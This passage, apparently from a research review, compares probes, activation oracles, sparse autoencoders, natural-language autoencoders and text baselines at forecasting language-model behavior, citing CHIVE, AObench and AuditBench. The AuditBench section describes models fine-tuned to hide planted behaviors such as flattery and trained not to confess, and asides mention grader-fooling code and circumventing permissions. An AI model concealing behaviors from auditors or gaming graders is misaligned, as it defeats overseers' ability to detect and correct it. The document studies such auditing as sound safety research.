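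The linear and SAE probes had the best g-mean², well ahead of every method that used only text. The attention probe, TF-IDF and the monitors were moderately above chance. But the probes and the monitors that gave scores had about equal AUROC. GPT-5.2 ranked the conversations about as well as the probes did, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. This task is therefore weak evidence that activations reveal more than the text does, which is unsurprising because Gemma writes openly about its distress.

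### What will the model say about its confidence?

In the follow-up task, Qwen3-32B reasons about a question and answers it, and the user then asks how confident it is on a scale from 1 to 10. One prompt asks whether a student who played video games all night should confess to the teacher. Qwen said the student should confess after two different chains of thought, but its average confidence was 9.67 after one and 6.87 after the other. Methods must predict from the chain of thought alone whether Qwen's rating will be higher or lower than usual.

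To get the labels, the researchers ran each prompt 100 times and picked the five chains of thought with the most unusual ratings. They inserted each one into 15 new conversations and kept it if it reliably shifted the rating by at least half a standard deviation.

No method had a g-mean² above 0.48, even on ethical dilemmas like those in the training data. The probes and TF-IDF scored highest on the dilemmas, but their scores fell almost to zero on math puzzles because they missed nearly all the cases of one type. The monitors scored lower on the dilemmas but dropped less, so they did best on unfamiliar inputs, though no method was much better than chance. The attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.60 on the puzzles, so it detected a weak signal but used the wrong cutoff.

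The design makes prediction harder because Qwen can't see its earlier reasoning when it rates its confidence, only the answer it gave the user. A method that reads the reasoning therefore has to predict that answer first and then the rating that follows from it. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a flaw and plan to fix it.

### Why word counts keep up with probes

TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form, it gives each word in a text the weight

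weight = (uses of the word in this text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If "the" appears in all of 1,000 chains of thought, its weight is zero. If "finally" appears in 100 of them, each use adds about 2.3. A simple classifier then learns which words point toward "yes". It ignores word order and knows nothing about what the words mean.

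Across the seven main tasks, which exclude certainty and sentence selection, only TF-IDF and the attention probe had median scores significantly above chance on unfamiliar inputs. Much of this difference comes from training. For the stopping task, TF-IDF and the probes learned from tens of thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a description of the task and at most a few examples. Comparing a probe with GPT-5.2 therefore mixes the effect of seeing activations with the effect of training. Ivanova and colleagues say their results don't show that probes or TF-IDF are better than language models at monitoring.

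TF-IDF is the fairer baseline for a probe, since it learns from the same labels, but it is weak because it uses only weighted word counts. A language model fine-tuned on the same text would be a stronger baseline. In Kirin's puzzle experiment, such a model did about as well as a probe that had clearly beaten word counts. The testbed's eight methods don't include a fine-tuned model, so even a probe that beats both TF-IDF and GPT-5.2 may not provide any information beyond what is in the text.

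### The tasks that look back

The other tasks concern reasoning that the model has already written. The first two rows of the table give g-mean² or a close variant. The third gives R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

| Task | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's opinion sway the model? | Best monitor 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Monitors and probes at chance; TF-IDF fell least |
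| Did a professor's opinion sway it? | Monitors 0.77, linear probe 0.66, TF-IDF 0.65, SAE probe 0.63, attention probe 0.60 | Attention probe 0.67, monitor without examples 0.46, TF-IDF 0.40 |
| How certain is it partway through? | Attention probe 0.42, monitors 0.25 and 0.24, TF-IDF 0.15, linear and SAE probes below 0 | Attention probe −0.88, monitors −1.64 and −2.28 |

A method could score well on the first task by detecting uncertainty rather than flattery. Qwen tended to be less certain when the user's opinion changed its answer, and a baseline that measured only this uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83.

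The certainty task measures how evenly Qwen's probability is spread over the options when it is forced to answer. The negative scores on unfamiliar inputs may come from a mismatch of scale. Qwen was almost always certain on one set of reading questions and often unsure on a set of logic problems. A probe that learned the typical level for one set will predict values that are too high or too low on another, even if it ranks the cases correctly.

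When the task was to recognize a rare answer, most methods barely beat chance on unfamiliar inputs. TF-IDF scored at chance on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs (0.246 and 0.241), which is why it kept 98 percent of its score. Monitors did better at judging whether a chain of thought was unusually long for its prompt, and the attention probe matched the strong monitors. A language model can estimate how long a normal solution would be, which isn't possible from word counts.

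No method was good at choosing which sentences to keep. The researchers compared Qwen's forced answer before and after removing sentences, and found that removing one badly chosen sentence could change the answer about as much as removing nearly all the early reasoning.

Two conference papers present other versions of the testbed. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* uses an earlier version with five tasks and reports that methods trained for a task do well, while standard monitors generalize poorly. The later *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* gives the monitors optimized prompts and adds human reviewers and a language-model agent with interpretability tools. The optimized monitors and the humans often did no better than chance. Trained classifiers, the agent and the monitors each did best on different tasks. An ensemble chosen by its results on familiar inputs beat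 the human reviewers on six of seven tasks with unfamiliar inputs.

### Asking an oracle

Unlike a probe, an activation oracle doesn't need new labels for each question, so it would be much more useful if its answers were good. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles directly on tasks from the testbed, and the oracles consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The main reason to use an oracle is therefore that it might answer questions it was never trained on.

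Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, using publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. They asked the oracles, for example, whether the model was uncertain and what about. A language model judged 49.4 percent of the answers to be vague or generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any math problem. More specific answers were often made up. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle said Qwen was considering how many eggs some hens had laid.

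Correct answers were also hard to credit to the activations, because oracles are good at text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues therefore ran tests in which reconstructing the nearby text would not help:

- **Arithmetic.** Qwen had to answer without reasoning, and the oracle had to forecast the number. It gave "10" or "12" whether the true answer was −8,369 or 138.
- **A user's opinion.** Qwen changed its answer to suit the user but never mentioned the user in its reasoning. The oracle's AUROC for detecting this was at most 0.60. For forecasting whether Qwen was about to answer A or B, it was 0.55.
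- **Missing information.** Qwen worked on puzzles with or without a necessary fact. The researchers put identical words into both chains of thought and gave the oracle the activations at those words. It gave the same verdict on whether anything was missing in 53 of 54 cases.

Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor result on users' opinions largely to the oracles' tendency to answer "No", which hid a strong signal (an AUROC of 0.83) in their own version of the task. This explanation doesn't fully settle the matter, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC, which shouldn't depend on a cutoff. Jakkli and colleagues may have computed theirs from written answers instead of from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Their test also had only twenty prompts, ten with the user's opinion and ten without.

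Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to backtrack, at 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10 percent of its answers were specific and correct. After they removed those that a language model could have worked out from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 chains of thought without changing the words at the measured position. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of them, each time repeating a keyword from just before that position.

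The oracle did better on multiple-choice questions about backtracking, getting 66 percent right against 47 percent for a language model that saw only the same few words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The oracle also beat that language model at predicting the next token (an F1 score of 0.38 against 0.30), a task close to what it was trained to do.

The conference version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that researchers always include a control run without activations. In a test on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them, because the censored facts were already in its weights.

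A later experiment is more favorable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests predictions of how a model will respond to a prompt, before it has written anything. For "Tell me a dad joke", one question is whether the reply will open with a greeting, a question to the user, the joke itself or a preamble. The correct answers come from running the model several times. Activation oracles chose correctly 71 percent of the time overall, more often than any other method in the comparison, including the paper's own. But researchers usually build an oracle from the same model that it reads, so it could do well by predicting its own reply. Testing a copy of the model given only the prompt would show how much of the 71 percent this explains.

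### AObench

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 evaluations, to measure the faults that Jakkli and colleagues had found. Two of them test forecasts of which option a model would choose if someone interrupted its reasoning and whether it is about to backtrack. Others measure whether the oracle's answers are vague or made up, and whether they change when the same words come from a different context.

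Bauer and colleagues then changed how they trained the oracle. The original training data included questions about details of a prompt, many of which the oracle probably couldn't answer from the activations, and they suspect that this taught oracles to guess. Replacing these with questions about the model's own upcoming reasoning raised the AObench score, which is adjusted for chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Replacing web pages with text the model had written, with no other change, raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274. The full recipe, which also used activations from five neighboring layers and a stronger input signal, reached 0.435.

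Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues describe the capability gains as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. They also mention an early experiment in which they trained a model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the result reliable enough to be strong evidence, but this text-only baseline matters most here. If the result held up, oracles would add little for someone who can already read the transcript.

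### The secret word

Some researchers avoid the problem of text inversion by testing for a fact that no text contains. They fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it, then ask an oracle for the word. This shows whether the oracle can read something from activations, although it doesn't involve forecasting the model's output.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test on four oracles with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples per method. Only the activations in the oracle's input differ between words, so without them it could be right at most 5 percent of the time. The researchers compared free-text answers with a method that makes the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words, and they also asked the oracle to state its confidence as a number. The AUROC here measures how well confidence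 separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Oracle | Right, free text | Right, scoring candidates | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of candidate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

When the oracle answered wrongly in free text, it almost never named another candidate. It wrote "secret" or "password" instead, or nothing. Such generic words take probability away from the right candidate, and scoring only the candidates prevents this. The oracle had often extracted more information from the activations than its written answer showed. The same could be true of the arithmetic test, since Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's unchosen answers.

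The oracles' stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B's oracle stated 100 percent on nearly every sample, and Qwen3.6-27B's stated higher confidence on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues recommend that an auditor who can't list the possible answers ask the same question 20 times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence. At the default sampling temperature, this share had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. Bauer and colleagues got a similar benefit from ten samples. Their oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time overall, but 94.3 percent of the time in the 19.4 percent of cases where at least eight samples agreed.

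### Do descriptions add anything to the text?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied two older ways to turn activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model's computation without training. LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, fine-tunes the model to answer questions about activations. Earlier work had tested both on facts, such as naming a country's currency from activations taken while the model read the country's name.

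The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64 percent, and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the baseline averaged 68 percent, LIT 61 percent, and Patchscopes 27 percent. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64 percent. The benchmark therefore could not distinguish a tool that reads a model's knowledge from one that recovers its input.

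They then fine-tuned Llama on facts about invented people. When names and attributes followed real-world patterns, LIT named a person's country correctly 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, accuracy fell to 3 percent because LIT kept giving the country that the name suggested. When the names and attributes were all made up, LIT and Patchscopes never answered correctly, although the fine-tuned model had learned the facts.

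The reverse experiment is even more damaging to LIT. Li and colleagues trained the model that describes activations on made-up facts, but not the model it was reading. LIT should then have scored zero, but it averaged 27 percent over six attributes, compared with 24 percent when both models had been trained on such facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers would have been lucky guesses, but LIT plainly wasn't reporting information from the other model.

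The secret-word results show that this failure isn't universal. Activation oracles, which have much more training than LIT, named words they could only have gotten from the activations. The secret word is probably also easier to find, because a model preparing a hint has to use the word, whereas a model reading a person's name may not retrieve that person's favorite food. Jakkli and colleagues add that fine-tuning of this kind may leave a strong, constant trace in the activations, which their oracle was good at detecting. When they steered a model very slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it appeared in the text.

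*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B identified attributes of a text more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. In one test, it had to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English, given either the essay or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from it. Across the attributes tested, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question. The descriptions evidently put the text's information in a form that Qwen3-8B could use. But Qwen3-8B was predicting labels that people had assigned to texts, so the result doesn't show that NLAs help forecast what a model will do.

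### Which rankings hold

The most consistent ranking in these studies is of ways to question an oracle. Scoring a list of candidates beat free text on all four oracles, and stated confidence was always the worst predictor. This affects comparisons with other tools, because a probe already chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, which puts an oracle that has to write its forecast in free text at a disadvantage.

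Linear and SAE probes performed similarly across the forecasting tasks. Both did very well on stopping, led on self-deletion, and failed on the follow-up question. The SAE probe showed no clear advantage with labels taken from the model's behavior, which matches what Kantamneni and colleagues found with labels assigned by people.

The ranking of probes and language-model monitors depends on the task and can reverse when the inputs change. On the professor task, a monitor scored highest on familiar inputs and the attention probe scored lowest. On unfamiliar questions about everyday physical tasks, the attention probe scored 0.21 higher than the monitor without examples.

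Whether a linear or an attention probe does better also depends on the task. The linear probe had the better g-mean² on self-deletion, while only the attention probe could estimate Qwen's certainty partway through its reasoning. This fits *Reasoning Theater*, where a linear probe missed answers that an attention probe found at other positions. Testing on a single activation from the end of the text will itself favor one of these probes.

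## Comparing tools on how behavior changes when the prompt changes

The forecasts so far are about what a model does with a given prompt. Predicting how its behavior will change when the prompt changes also requires knowing what the behavior depends on.

Counterfactual simulatability is how far an explanation helps an observer make such predictions. Let x be a prompt, x′ an edited version of it, and r(x) the share of runs on x that show some behavior. The observer predicts whether the edit changes the behavior by at least some amount d:

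|r(x′) − r(x)| ≥ d

An explanation's score is how much more accurate predictions of the model's behavior are with it than without it. Suppose someone explains that an agent calls its volume control because the user wrote "loud". If they are right, deleting that word should stop the calls. Researchers can delete it and count the remaining calls, so they can score the explanation without knowing the true cause.

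### Experiments with people and their substitutes

The first experiments of this kind used small classifiers and are now interesting mainly for their design. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited undergraduates to predict the outputs of two models. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census-style data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

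In the counterfactual test, a student saw an input, its correct label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. The student then repeated the predictions while also seeing explanations of the original outputs. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong outputs as right ones, so that students couldn't succeed by working out the correct label. In a second test, called forward simulation, students studied explained examples and then predicted outputs for new inputs.

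Only two of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain. Explanations that showed the most similar example the model had learned raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points. LIME, which estimates how much each input feature pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points. With 20 overlapping comparisons, about one such result could be due to chance. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for an output, but these ratings did not detectably predict whether they would answer the altered case correctly.

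Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues used small machine-learning models in their place in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They trained these models on the information that a person would see. One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a given input feature rose. The trained predictor was right 99.7 percent of the time with LIME explanations and 60.3 percent without explanations. People recruited online were right 69 percent of the time with LIME and 49 percent without explanations. The simulation correctly ranked LIME as the most useful of three methods but greatly overstated how much it would help people. It tests whether a trained predictor can use the information provided, which people may not manage to do.

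*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the observer. It asked yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as moral dilemmas and flattery, and avoided questions with objectively correct answers because GPT-4 could have predicted those answers from its own knowledge of the subject. Each question came from a template with five variable phrases, and the test questions included phrases absent from the training questions. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the studied model's probability of answering "yes" to each, with or without explanations, then predicted that model's probability for a new question.

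The score was the KL divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, where lower is better. Without explanations, it averaged 0.10 for one small model and 0.08 for another. With four kinds of explanation, including the models' own stated reasons, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no kind of explanation consistently helped.

To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula and wrote accurate explanations of it by hand. A rough description cut GPT-4's divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights cut it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could benefit from a good explanation, at least of something simple. Ten human predictors also did no better overall with explanations from the four methods, though some explanations helped them on questions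 about hiring.

### How CHIVE builds its questions

These tests relied on classifiers or templates that researchers had set up in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations and then finds out which edits change it. One of its finds concerns a line of code in an animation script:

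randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The function takes a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When asked to explain the script, Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE investigated the mistake in four steps.

1. **Sample.** CHIVE ran Gemma on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each.
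2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and looked for unexpected behavior that occurred at least 30 percent of the time. It then wrote a yes/no question for detecting the behavior in a single response. Another model answered this question for all 30 responses about the script and found the mistake in 26 of them.
3. **Investigate.** An agent built on Opus edited the prompt in various ways, collected 30 new responses each time and counted the mistakes with the same question. When it renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 was wrong.
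4. **Verify.** A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation, which was that the parameter names had misled Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

They don't treat the explanation as ground truth, since a language model wrote it and it may be incomplete. The labels come only from the measured rates. Each investigation supplies up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Applied to some of the edits in the randomNum investigation, the thresholds work like this:

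| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Change from 87% | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename both parameters to "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 points | True |
| Rename only "max" | 17% | −70 points | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 points | None |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 points | None |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% | −13 points | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | +7 points | False |

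The gap between the thresholds protects against noise, since with 30 responses before and after an edit, the measured change can have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are also hard to rule out by common sense, because the investigating agent thought each of those edits was worth trying. For example, many readers would expect the explanatory comment to fix Gemma's mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues then removed claims with vague causes, claims whose edits changed several things at once, and claims they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 of the original 4,433 for Gemma.

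### Three tools and no uplift

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the conversation and one claim, then gives a probability that the claim is true. It does this with the text alone and with each of three tools. With a tool, it can make up to five calls before it answers. Depending on the tool, each call lets it ask an activation oracle about a stretch of the conversation, get NLA descriptions at up to 32 positions, or get the most active SAE features at up to 32 positions.

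The tools can only read activations. If the predictor could edit the prompt or steer Gemma, it could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict.

The table gives the AUROC for Opus and for two other predictors that took the same test.

| Predictor | Text only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
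| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result by allowing two or ten tool calls instead of five, and 16 or 64 positions instead of 32. Opus's AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token so that it didn't have to choose positions, and this didn't help either.

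The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and for Gemma when the four researchers put the removed claims back. It is also more credible because all four had worked on activation oracles, and three on NLAs, so they had reason to hope the tools would work.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what its choice depends on. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that revealed the effect of list position would have provided information missing from the transcript.

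### What the tool outputs leave out

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer on 16 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. More than 80 percent of these changes were toward "the edit has no effect". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones, and these shifts roughly canceled out.

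Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because their outputs almost never link a cause to a behavior. In the randomNum case, an explanation would have to connect the names "max" and "min" to the wrong range. NLA descriptions usually mention both the feature an edit targets and the behavior, but the predictor can already see both in the conversation. A judge model looked for explicit statements that one caused the other and found them for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Checking the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2 percent.

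The judge found weaker hints of the proposed cause in 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the text-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001. This analysis covers only NLAs, so the oracles and SAEs may have failed for other reasons.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The text-only predictor gave a probability of 0.56 that changing this default would change Gemma's choice, and it did. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. But they led the predictor to conclude that Gemma had chosen a celebrity, and it wrongly lowered the probability to 0.32.

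The NLA helped in another case, where Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor inferred that the reminder would have no effect and lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. Gemma did keep its recommendation.

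The activations may not contain the missing link. They record what Gemma computed for one prompt, whereas the claim is about how the result varies across prompts, which depends on the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that the link could be present and current tools fail to extract it. Their experiments can't tell which explanation is right. They also don't know the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

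### Behaviors planted by fine-tuning

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and an investigator tries to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained in 14 behaviors, including flattery, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising everything Anthropic's researchers show the model.

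They planted each behavior using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. Tools that read or changed activations helped on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Five such tools averaged 46.9 percent success on these models, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

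Activation oracles were among the best of these five tools, while SAEs helped little overall. The best tools in the whole benchmark didn't use activations. One of them had another model write many text openings for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58 percent.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the uplift in auditing games as clear, but *AuditBench* shows that it depends heavily on how researchers planted the behavior. *AuditBench* also doesn't test NLAs.

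Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the trace that such fine-tuning leaves in the activations, which Jakkli and colleagues also pointed out. An investigator can find a secret word, for example, by looking in the activations for concepts that don't appear in the text. This doesn't work for Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because the cause is in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

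The investigator's job is also different. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, a tool only needs to suggest a good question for the agent to ask the model. One planted behavior was skepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behavior, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and led the agent to ask about policy. CHIVE's predictor starts with a specific hypothesis and has to judge whether it is true, without asking the model follow-up questions.

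A tool that is good at suggesting hypotheses could therefore fail CHIVE's test and still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such suggestions help much in explaining a single known behavior. They took four cases in which NLAs had suggested a cause, including the rhyme that Claude planned in advance, and described each behavior to older Claude models without mentioning the cause. For every case, the models guessed the correct cause within three tries in at least 60 percent of attempts. But the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

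### Claims in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card that reports its safety tests. Anthropic's system cards use interpretability tools to support statements about a model, for example that it regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a statement reassures readers only because it suggests that the model would not have acted the same way if it had thought the action was wrong. Their results suggest that activation-reading tools provide limited evidence for such implicit claims about what would happen under other conditions.

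Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as "suggestive evidence", and that researchers should check them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could conclude from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added.

The test differs from this use in ways that could make the tools look worse than they are. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more reliable than average ones. And a reading that detects concealment can be useful even if it doesn't explain what caused the concealment.

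CHIVE can also test only causes that someone can change by editing a prompt, and in those cases running the edited prompt is better than any forecast. Tools matter most where this is impossible, for example when nobody can write a prompt that removes only the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier, checkable cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. Such failure at least means that anyone who relies on a tool in the uncheckable cases needs other evidence that it works there.

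### Training models to forecast themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model was asked whether a given edit would have changed what it did. Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims from simulated safety tests that were unlike the training conversations. On every test set, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same text.

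On the unfiltered claims, the two models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, with most of the advantage on claims whose causes were vague. This is relevant to the tools' failure because it shows that better predictions than Opus's were possible, at least on those claims.

The training also generalized to a task with hints. In one version, a user describes a personal conflict and adds an opinion about who was at fault, and the model must predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. Afterward, it answered "yes" in 82 percent of the cases where the verdict would change and 9 percent of those where it wouldn't. The larger model got better at ranking the cases but still answered "yes" in only 11 percent of those where the verdict would change.

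A model might predict itself well because it can use information about its own internal state that outsiders lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and Qwen on claims about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and vice versa, so the researchers found no evidence that models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

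Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained each model to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint. Qwen's F1 score was 87.0 out of 100, and Llama's was 70.5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it might appear on their more varied task with more training data. The exam task may also favor self-prediction because Qwen can work out how it would answer without the hint, while Llama has to guess how Qwen would answer.

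Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models, which then predicted the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about the effects that were often wrong.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

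A probe trained for one kind of prompt change might succeed where general-purpose tools fail. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested whether a probe could predict when an irrelevant detail would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail was the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor was 10 or 80 square meters, but it was less confident with the larger floor.

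The researchers built 155 sets of four prompts that differed only in such a detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They measured the model's sensitivity to it as

S = max_j [ln p(y | x₀) − ln p(y | x_j)]

where y is the right answer, x₀ is the original prompt and x_j is one of the three variants. They counted a set as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, which means that some variant cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 sets in the main analysis and Llama 3.1 8B on 32. Only 25 sets affected both, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem.

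Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen's activations at the end of the prompt, averaged over the four versions, and compared it with other predictors on 135 sets:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict whether Qwen answers correctly | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Classifier using Qwen's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
| Comparison of Qwen's outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
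| Word counts from the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on Qwen's chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Language model acting as judge | 0.480 |

The probe scored well compared with word counts and a language model, but it led the uncertainty classifier by only 0.033. That classifier uses only the probabilities that Qwen computes for its next token. The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the true difference could be zero or fairly large in either direction. The probe's score is also slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the best of 28 layers. When they gave the probe only one version of each problem, it reached 0.747, so it did not depend on seeing the edited prompts.

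The probe may partly have detected which problems were hard, since the probe for correct answers did just as well. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score that correctness could explain, its AUROC was still 0.738. They recommend comparing any probe with a trained uncertainty baseline on the same cases, because weaker baselines can make reading activations seem more useful than it is. The probe scored 0.750 on whole areas of physics that it had not seen in training, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the result with shuffled labels.

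## Forecasting behavior on unfamiliar inputs and after further training

Someone who has watched an agent handle many requests can often guess what it will do with the next one. The guess is much less reliable for a new kind of request, because models that behave identically on every familiar input can behave differently elsewhere. Interpretability tools would be most useful in these cases, but they may also stop working. Many methods in Ivanova and colleagues' testbed did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusals that researchers found on chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text.

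### Networks that learn different rules from the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks, built like language models, to label strings of parentheses "true" or "false". In the training data, every true string, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was also properly nested. Every false string, such as)), was neither. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to position j in a string of length n, the counting rule requires only

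o(n) = c(n)

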